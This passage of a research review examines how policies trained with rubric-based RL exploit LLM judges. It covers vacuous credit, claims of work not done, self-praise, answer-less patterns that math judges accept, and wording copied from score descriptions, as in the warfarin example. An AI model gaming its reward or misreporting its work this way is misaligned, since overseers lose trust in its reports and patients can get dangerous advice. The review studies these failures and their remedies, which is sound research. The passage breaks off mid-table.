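The judge's most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting a response that met one required part of a criterion but missed another. It did this even though it was instructed to answer "false" if any part was missing.

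The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a basic difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the blind spots of one model. The consistent mix also suggests that the policy didn't settle on a single trick. But the analysis could have missed a trick tied to particular content, because GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave the subject matter out of its descriptions.

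### Does credit depend on the required content?

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this by deleting the content that a criterion asks for. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says that guidelines differ between regions, but it doesn't ask where the patient lives and gives no check-up frequency. The judge credits the criterion anyway, which Fan and Yoon call "vacuous credit".

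GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that a judge had marked correct during training. One version removed everything that satisfied the chosen criterion and kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed the generic statements and kept everything that satisfied the criterion. The table shows how often each version still received credit for the criterion.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
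|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A reliable judge would withdraw nearly all the credit in the first case. Both judges kept most of it, although the newer one was more sensitive to the deletion. The true figures could be somewhat lower if GPT-5.5 left some of the required content behind. Some of the original responses may have lacked the content, leaving nothing to delete, but crediting them would still be a mistake.

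One such mistake can make training reinforce a response it would otherwise discourage. In the headache example, the bare warning scored 0.4 under the weighted sum and had an advantage of −0.45, so training discouraged it. If the judge wrongly credits it with naming an alternative painkiller, its score rises to 0.7 and its advantage to +0.23, so training reinforces it even though it doesn't tell the patient what to take.

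Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini went better, with the reference score rising for 250 steps before it slipped. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two studies used different policies, prompts and panels, and Fan and Yoon ran only one seed per configuration.

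A policy can also earn credit by claiming to have done work that it hasn't done. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. Regrading the responses with instructions not to reward such claims alone lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions may have made the judge stricter in other ways too, so the claims may not account for the whole drop. By step 600, all eight responses had full marks in 41% of groups. In those groups the rubric score, like a gate that everything passes, could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

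As a remedy, *MetaRubric* splits each verdict into three scores. The judge rates whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. *MetaRubric* also rewords and reweights criteria during training, and adds a reward that depends on whether a small model can answer questions about the case from the response alone.

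With three small models, this method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. PubMedQA has fixed answers, so a lenient judge can't have produced the gain. However, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, got Qwen3-8B to 76.6% without these changes, against 76.8% for the full method. In Fan and Yoon's tests on a smaller model, removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 2.6 on a dental benchmark. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered them further, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. The checks seem to help, but they explain only part of the improvement.

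### When the rubric rewards a worse answer

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still favour the worse response if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues examined this in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared responses from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when first judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they then judged without it.

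For the comparison without a rubric, the panel models rated five qualities from 1 to 7 and gave a separate overall rating. They judged each pair of responses in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first or second.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
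| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Overall quality fell less with a strong training judge than with a weak one, but it still fell. In GPT-5.4's ratings, it dropped by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

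The 78.4% figure depends partly on the instructions for the comparison, which told the panel models to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counts errors instead of measuring the share of claims that are wrong, so a longer answer scores lower even if its error rate is the same. This is a defensible way to judge medical advice, since every false claim could hurt someone, but it penalises the kind of answer the training produced. Human experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria but didn't make the overall comparison, so whether doctors or patients would also prefer the original model is unknown.

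### Criteria that ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics reward additions too heavily. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a list of at least three symptoms of a condition, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require something to be absent or correct, such as not fabricating eligibility rules, carried only 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

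This imbalance is easy to create by accident, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead. The headache rubric has the same weakness. All four of its criteria are met by including something or using a certain style, so a reply could meet them all, recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol and still score 1.0.

In the medical run with the strong judge, the policy met 27.6% of the presence criteria by weight before training and 42.5% afterwards. For the absence and correctness criteria, the figure fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in criteria that ask for safety disclaimers. This matters for safety gates because disclaimers can become boilerplate. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

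Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's responses at different stages of training to see whether these changes went together. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The longer responses seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

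All of this is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on a rubric with a different balance, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the decline in quality. Their results suggest that the imbalance isn't the only cause of the longer responses, because with the same medical rubrics, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one.

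Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where absence and correctness criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. A more likely reason is that responses grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length.

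A direct test would train the same policy with the same judge on two rubrics that differ only in how heavily they weight errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries a redesigned medical rubric, ProRubric, which is relevant to whether one failed criterion should cancel the whole score.

Rubric training can also damage basic fluency in creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repeated phrases in stories by Qwen3-4B. The repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after ordinary rubric training, and stray non-English tokens appeared mid-sentence. A method that combined a curriculum with rewards from comparing pairs of stories lowered the score to 7.5, so training a model to write for a judge doesn't have to make it more repetitive.

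### Which biases a policy finds first

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which of its biases a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second judge only looks for a chosen feature. The training reward is

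$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which is large for a rubric score between 0 and 1. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The clean score can still contain the judge's natural biases. In a small check, it differed from scores given by two of the researchers by 0.095 on average.

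Wang and colleagues tried four biases, each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks. The judge favoured certain words (such as "empower" on VerInstruct), a warm or polite closing, a fixed format such as a three-part structure, or a statement praising the response itself. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the biased score was clearly above the clean one and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

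| Dataset | Added bias | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | none |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | none |

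*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hacking as setting in late in training. CHERRL suggests that the timing depends heavily on the bias. It attributes the two runs without hacking to how rarely the policy wrote a polite closing in instruction-following tasks or used the rigid format for medical questions. The policy might have found these biases in a longer run.

The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in a good response with the odds of finding it in a bad one. It covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and a response counted as good if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and bad responses. For self-praise on VerInstruct, the odds were about half as high in good responses as in bad ones.

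Features that accompany good answers should be easier for the policy to find, because training already reinforces the responses that contain them. Suppose good responses have a clean score of 0.7, poor ones have 0.3, and a certain phrase and self-praise each add 0.5. If the phrase appears mostly in good responses, it raises their total to 1.2, far above the rest of the group. If self-praise appears mostly in poor responses, it raises their total to 0.8, barely above a good response without it. Training then reinforces self-praise much less, at least until the policy starts to write good responses that also contain it.

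The results fit this explanation only roughly. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the odds ratio was lower, but each dataset had only three runs. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench, yet hacking began much later for the format bias. Datasets can only be compared loosely, but something besides the odds ratio must also affect the timing. The size of the bonus is one factor, since hacking of the word bias on HealthBench began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

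Finding a bias and exploiting it fully are separate stages. In most of the hacked runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the onset. The format feature spread much more slowly, probably because the format is hard for such a small model to produce. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

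The biases that the policy found last did the most damage. Training without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. With the word and tone biases, the policy still finished slightly above its starting point, at 44.4 and 43.2. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three hacked policies trained on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model, and self-praise was again the worst. (Wang and colleagues also used these runs to test an agent that searches training logs for the onset, which is a matter of detection.)

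How often the policy already produces a feature may matter more than whether the feature accompanies good answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. These judges sometimes accept a response that contains no answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 such patterns before GRPO and how often the judge accepted it, and called the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time earns an undeserved reward in 1.2% of responses, or about three times in a step with 256 responses.

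Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of their 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6. A judge's worst flaw may therefore do no harm if the policy almost never produces outputs that trigger it. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and hardly ever produced the patterns naturally, so the researchers had to plant them in its earlier fine-tuning data. In three runs without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

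Exploitation also appeared only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This matches how GRPO works, since it gives a very large advantage to a lone false pass in a group of failures. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first. Each time, the judge accepted the second pattern more often, so training favoured it once the first pattern filled most of the group. An audit before training can therefore identify the loophole that a policy is likely to find first, but the policy may end up using a different one.

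## How do the written descriptions of score levels steer the judge?

Most of the rubrics in those experiments consisted of pass-or-fail criteria. Others, such as those of *PatientAgentBench*, use a scale from 1 to 5 with written descriptions of the scores. Developers write these descriptions to make scoring more consistent, but they also let the judge pick the score whose description the response most resembles, without checking whether the response does what the description says.

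In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat scoring against written level descriptions as a multiple-choice question in which the judge picks the best-fitting option. Their experiments and others show that judges' scores depend partly on how the options are laid out. A model trained against such a judge could plausibly learn to imitate the wording of the top level, but this is an inference from how judges behave and from related training results.

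### A scale with descriptions at 1, 3 and 5

In the earlier example of the patient on warfarin, a rubric might score how well a reply considers the user's other medicines, with a pass mark of 4.

| Score | Level description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends a painkiller without considering the user's other medicines |
| 3 | Mentions that medicines can interact, but does not apply this to the user |
| 5 | Carefully considers the user's other medicines and gives clear advice tailored to them |

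The table below shows the score that each of three replies deserves for its advice, and the score level whose wording the reply most resembles.

| Reply | Deserved score | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop taking the ibuprofen. With warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. Ask your clinic about paracetamol." | 5 | none |
| "Some painkillers interact with other medicines, so check the leaflet first." | 3 | 3 |
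| "I have carefully considered your other medicines, and this advice is tailored to them. Ibuprofen is fine if you take it with food." | 1 | 5 |

A judge that follows the wording of the score descriptions passes the third reply, which is dangerous. It has little basis for passing the first reply, which deserves the top score but shares almost no words with that score's description.

How good a reply must be to pass depends on whether the judge uses level 4, which the rubric doesn't describe. Suppose a reply falls between the descriptions of levels 3 and 5. A judge that gives only scores with descriptions passes the reply if it is more than halfway from level 3 to level 5. A judge that treats 4 as the midpoint and rounds to the nearest score passes it if it is only a quarter of the way.

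The second reply might pass if the policy just added "I have carefully considered your other medicines". The policy normally can't see the rubric, but phrases like this are common in model-written text, so it could produce one by chance. If that reply were the only pass in its group, GRPO would reinforce it strongly.

Clearer descriptions would help, but the levels on many scales differ only in degree. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official scoring form for the ASAP 2.0 essay dataset, which requires "clear and consistent mastery" for a 6, "reasonably consistent mastery" for a 5 and "adequate mastery" for a 4. The wording alone doesn't settle where these lines fall, but human raters can learn this by studying essays that others have scored.

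### Behavioural descriptions in human rating

Psychologists were working on how to describe score levels long before LLM judges existed. In 1963 Smith and Kendall proposed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales, which illustrate the levels with examples of behaviour instead of labels such as "good" or "poor". They developed the method with nurses. One group wrote examples of behaviour for each quality on the scale, and another group judged which quality each example illustrated. Smith and Kendall left out examples that the second group couldn't place reliably.

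Murphy and Constans argued in 1987 that such examples can bias ratings. A nurse who is usually careless might once do exactly what a high score level describes, and a rater who remembers that incident may give the nurse that score.

The human rater in this case has at least seen the behaviour, whereas an LLM judge scoring a written reply may see only a claim of it, such as "I have carefully considered your other medicines".

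### Changing the scale but not the response

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the presentation of a scale affects scores. Five models scored the same responses several times on a scale from 1 to 5, with a description at every level. The researchers listed the levels from 5 down to 1, shuffled them, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how many scores differed from those given under the standard layout on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

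| Judge | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

The judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so the layout probably caused most of these changes. All five judges are older models, and current ones may be more consistent.

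Most of the changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's changed scores by an average of 1.2 points. No layout shifted any judge's correlation with human scores on this dataset by more than about 0.03, and several layouts improved it slightly. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore look stable while the layout changes a fifth or more of its individual scores. These changes matter more when there is a pass mark, especially if scores cluster around it. GPT-4o tended to give scores of 4, so a one-point drop could turn many passes into fails if the pass mark were 4.

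Xu and colleagues separated a judge's preference for a position in the list of score levels from its preference for a particular score. They showed each response to six open models ten times, changing the order of the five levels so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last (27.8% against 16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly between positions.

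They then fitted a model of the choice. For a given response, the appeal of level $\ell$ in position $s$ is

$$u_{\ell s} = \gamma_\ell + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s$$

Here $\gamma_\ell$ is how well the response fits the description, $\beta_\ell$ is the judge's general leaning towards that score, and $\alpha_s$ is its leaning towards that position. The probability of choosing a level is proportional to $e^{u_{\ell s}}$. The standard deviation of $\alpha_s$ across positions was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. If two levels are otherwise equally likely but one has a position advantage of one standard deviation, Gemma-3-27B would choose that level 67% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 54%. Position therefore matters most when a response falls between two levels, which is where a pass mark has to separate good responses from bad ones.

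The formula doesn't specify whether the fit, $\gamma_\ell$, reflects what the response does or just how it is worded. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues can separate these, because they changed the scale and kept the responses the same. Their results show that judges' scores depend on more than the meaning of the levels, but not that judges match wording.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate responses per prompt, both by their scores under the standard order and by their average scores over ten orders. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these differences may be broken ties, since four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often tie and averages tie less.

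Instructions did little to reduce the position bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order lowered the spread of $\alpha_s$ by 1%, and having it check step by step lowered the spread by 8%. Presenting the levels as prose instead of a list increased the spread by 21%. Two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, lowered it the most, by 34%. Averaging over different orders was more useful for matching human scores. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, while repeating the standard order ten times gave 8%.

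The wording of a rubric can matter as much as its layout. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study by Weng and colleagues in which minor rewording changed safety judges' verdicts, regardless of the behaviour they were judging. Judges may also favour certain numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that Asato and colleagues estimated these preferences by having models generate random numbers, and used the results to correct the score probabilities.

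### Scales with few descriptions or none

Removing the level descriptions wouldn't remove these problems. In a second set of tests, Xu and colleagues gave the judge a short description of each criterion and a range of 1 to 5, but didn't explain what each score meant. The judge scored several criteria at once, and the order of the criteria affected the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points.

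Telling the judge what to look for seems to help. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score sets of four responses from 1 to 10 and counted how often it gave the best one the highest score. Adding one sentence on what mattered for that type of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Mathematics improved by 12 points, while most other categories changed little. The sentence described the quality as a whole, not each score level, so the result doesn't show whether a scale with level descriptions works better than a scale without them.

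Many scales, like the 1–3–5 example, describe only some of their levels, and human raters can be reluctant to use the scores in between. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed a rubric of 16 criteria that three university students of Korean had used to score 30 essays. The rubric described only some of the possible scores on each criterion, such as 1 and 5 but nothing between them for the depth of the evidence. It didn't explain how to interpret scores between the described levels, and only 47 of the 1,440 scores fell there. If an LLM judge behaves in the same way, a pass mark of 4 on the headache scale is effectively a pass mark of 5.

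Describing too few levels may also make a judge less reliable. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with scales of two, three, five and nine levels, and the judge had to choose one of the levels shown. For five of the six judges, the position bias was 1.5 to 3 times as strong with two levels as with three. This is probably because a middling response fits neither extreme, so the descriptions give the judge little basis for choosing. The same may not apply to a yes-or-no criterion, where the judge decides whether something is present rather than which of two descriptions is closer.

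### When most scores reach the top level

In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5 under the standard layout. Scores like these give little guidance on which of the better responses to reinforce, and most responses would meet nearly any pass mark.

Human raters can also give mostly top scores. Park and Han's study included 24 essays written by LLMs, each scored by three raters, for a total of 72 ratings per criterion. The raters gave full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for a suitably formal style in 70. To reach the top level for spelling, an essay only needed to have errors in fewer than 1% of its words.

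The raters may have been right. LLMs spell well, and these essays predate the rubric, so no model had optimised them for it. But the two criteria accounted for 8.2 of the 18.4 points by which the LLM essays outscored the students'. The students scored higher on creative content, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 1.4 for the LLMs, though the raters agreed poorly on this criterion.

The sample is small, and the raters had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from LLMs. They also guessed the source of each essay as they scored it, which could have influenced their scores. Still, the spelling result shows how a level description can be useless before training begins. If every response already meets the top description, the criterion doesn't affect which ones GRPO reinforces.

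### Would a policy learn to copy the top description?

The closest evidence from training comes from *OPD Before RL*, whose policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, but the result doesn't show whether the policy had learned the wording of any particular level. The third reply about warfarin makes the same kind of claim in the words of level 5. Wang and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to praise its own response, but it did so only after they added a bonus for self-praise. The loose matches that Mahmoud and colleagues found involved yes-or-no criteria. None of these experiments tests separately whether a policy learns to imitate level descriptions, and Xu and colleagues didn't train a model on their scores.

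Models can write to a level description if they see it. Li and colleagues needed sample answers worth 1 to 4 points, so they had one model write an answer to fit each description and another check that it matched, and they tried again if the check failed. This amounts to a small search for text that a judge will assign to a chosen level. Passing the check doesn't show whether an answer had the quality described or only sounded as if it did.

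A direct test of whether a policy imitates the wording of its scale would be to train two copies on scales that mean the same thing but use different words. If each copy adopted its own scale's vocabulary and lost marks when scored on the other scale, that would be strong evidence of imitation.

### Quoted evidence and calibrated boundaries

Hong and colleagues designed a scoring method, RULERS, that makes the judge less free to choose a level by impression. It has three stages.

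A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, typically of 20 items grouped under a few qualities such as organisation or use of evidence. The judge uses the same checklist for every text, so it doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time.

Second, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supports its decisions with quotations. A program checks that the quoted words appear in the text. The judge must also explain why each quality doesn't deserve a score one level higher or lower. The score for a quality is calculated from the item marks. On a scale of 1 to 5, five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 earn 7 of 10 possible points, which gives 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8, rounded to 4. The judge doesn't have to choose the closest description, and a score of 4 has a meaning even if the rubric never describes it.

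Third, RULERS adjusts the results to match human scoring. It uses 200 texts with human scores to learn how the judge's marks relate to those scores, then sets the boundaries between scores so that each score is about as common as it was among the human raters. If people gave the top score to a tenth of the 200 texts, only about the top tenth receive it. This would correct a judge like DeepSeek-V3 that gives too many 5s. But the boundaries stay fixed afterwards, so a policy that learned to raise its checklist marks could still get the top score much more often.

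The table compares RULERS with simply asking GPT-4o-mini for a score. The figures are quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human scores and penalises larger disagreements more heavily. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Dataset | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS without quotations | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
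| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| DREsS (learners' essays) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| WebNLG (text from data) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Agreement improved on all four datasets, and calibration explains only part of the gain. With GPT-4o-mini, agreement also stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reversed or reworded the rubric. The contribution of the quotations is less certain, because they added between 0.02 and 0.05, which is close to the standard errors of the comparison. A simpler checklist method beat RULERS on SummHF with both Llama models.

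Some of RULERS's advantage over calibrated direct scores on essays may come from essay length, which a policy can easily change. In Hong and colleagues' published worked example, RULERS's calibration stage uses length as well as the judge's marks, whereas the calibrated direct score uses only the original score.

The quotation check stops a judge from inventing evidence, but an empty claim can still pass it. The third reply about warfarin contains the words "I have carefully considered your other medicines". If the checklist item is whether the reply considers the user's medicines, the judge could quote those words and mark the item 2, and the program would accept the evidence. If the item is whether the reply warns about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the reply contains nothing suitable to quote. The protection therefore depends on how specific the checklist is. Hong and colleagues acknowledge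 that a transparent, standardised evaluator may be easier to optimise against, and they tested RULERS only on existing texts, not on a policy trained to raise its scores.

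## Should one failed criterion void the whole score?

When a response fails a criterion, a rubric can deduct that criterion's points or cancel the whole score. Cancelling the score is meant to stop a model from making up for missed essentials with easy extras, which a model trained on a weighted sum learned to do in experiments on medical questions. Having the judge give one overall score for the checklist worked about as well as cancelling. Cancelling also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, so it suits a few criteria that the judge can check reliably better than a long checklist.

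### How easy criteria pay for a missed one

A weighted sum gives the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to meet. A medical rubric might have 30 equally weighted criteria, one requiring the right decision about whether the patient needs emergency care and others requiring reminders to rest or drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while each reminder takes one sentence. A response that gets the decision wrong but includes two extra reminders scores higher than an otherwise identical response that gets it right.

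*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and argues that a policy trained to maximise the expected score has no reason to prefer the harder skill. This describes what the reward favours, but doesn't prove what training will produce. Compensation can also be reasonable, as when a good extra suggestion in a list of gift ideas makes up for a weak one. It is a fault when failing one criterion makes the rest of the response useless or dangerous.

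### Higher coverage, worse answers

To test the argument, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps with a weighted sum, using three random seeds. They then scored the trained model on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the detailed checklists used in training. Appropriateness is the score on 34 consensus criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use. One of these criteria is that the response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

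Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment with regular checkpoints, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps. The average response grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both coverage and appropriateness. It agreed with physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1), but did worse on complex responses. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. When a model from the same family as the training judge did the scoring, coverage still rose and appropriateness still fell, but the gain was much larger (17.7 points) and the loss much smaller (8.2 points).

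### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric, the remedy that the researchers propose, reduces the number of items that can make up for one another. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, arranging tests and deciding what happens next. It rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that fails the group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is

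$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. One failure makes the product zero, so the whole group earns nothing. If the policy complies with each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the gain from getting better at one criterion is

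$$\frac{\partial E[\tilde{R}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

A criterion is worth its group's share of the weight, multiplied by the chance that the response meets every other criterion in the group. Meeting one more criterion therefore earns little in a group that the policy usually fails, but a lot when it was the only one missing.

In the headache example, suppose one group contains the alternative painkiller and the ibuprofen warning (total weight 6), and the other contains the cause and plain language (total weight 4). If the policy names an alternative 90% of the time, raising the chance of a warning by 10 percentage points adds 0.054 to the expected reward with grouping. If the policy names an alternative only 10% of the time, the same increase adds 0.006. Under the weighted sum, it adds 0.03 in both cases.

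The four replies now score 1.0, 0.4, 0 and 0. The reply without the warning keeps the points for its explanation, and its advantage under GRPO is still positive, at +0.12 compared with +0.45 under the weighted sum. The groups' points are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. The reply that gives only the warning drops from 0.4 to 0 because it doesn't name an alternative. To reward the warning by itself, a rubric author would have to give it its own group.

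The table shows the medical results for several versions of the reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Full ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
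| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. This is the best evidence that how verdicts are combined matters, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, and neither did shortening the average response by 42%. A strong KL penalty (0.04) raised appropriateness to 49.3 but also removed most of the gain in coverage, so it helped mainly by preventing the policy from changing.

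The table doesn't show that a hard condition is necessary. Partial credit for each group did as well as a pass-or-fail verdict, and so did one overall score from 1 to 10 for the original checklist, so the researchers don't claim that hard conditions are better. In all the successful versions, the judge doesn't score each criterion separately and add up the results.

Even with ProRubric, responses still scored far below the untrained model's on appropriateness and still averaged 9,800 characters. It is uncertain whether rewriting the groups helps. When GPT-5.6-luna rescored the responses for appropriateness, plain grouping got 22.4, the overall score 21.6 and ProRubric 20.3. All three scored higher than the weighted sum (14.4) but lower than the untrained model (33.7).

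The rubric's content mattered about as much as how the scores were combined. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With it, the plain weighted sum reached 34.2 on appropriateness, close to the 34.9 from grouping, without losing coverage. They don't count this as part of their method, since the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' held-out criteria. It also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Still, the result fits the explanation of Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, so the two explanations seem complementary.

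Another result suggests that rubric scores do less harm when developers use them to select training examples. Fine-tuning the model on responses chosen as the best of six by rubric score raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. Picking the best of six applies far less optimisation pressure than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, but the examples may also have been better than anything the small model would write. With this approach, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science test fell by 5.1 points, and by 12.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

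### Testing a reward with edited answers

A developer can check for some of these incentives before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and measured how much each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped without rewriting | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
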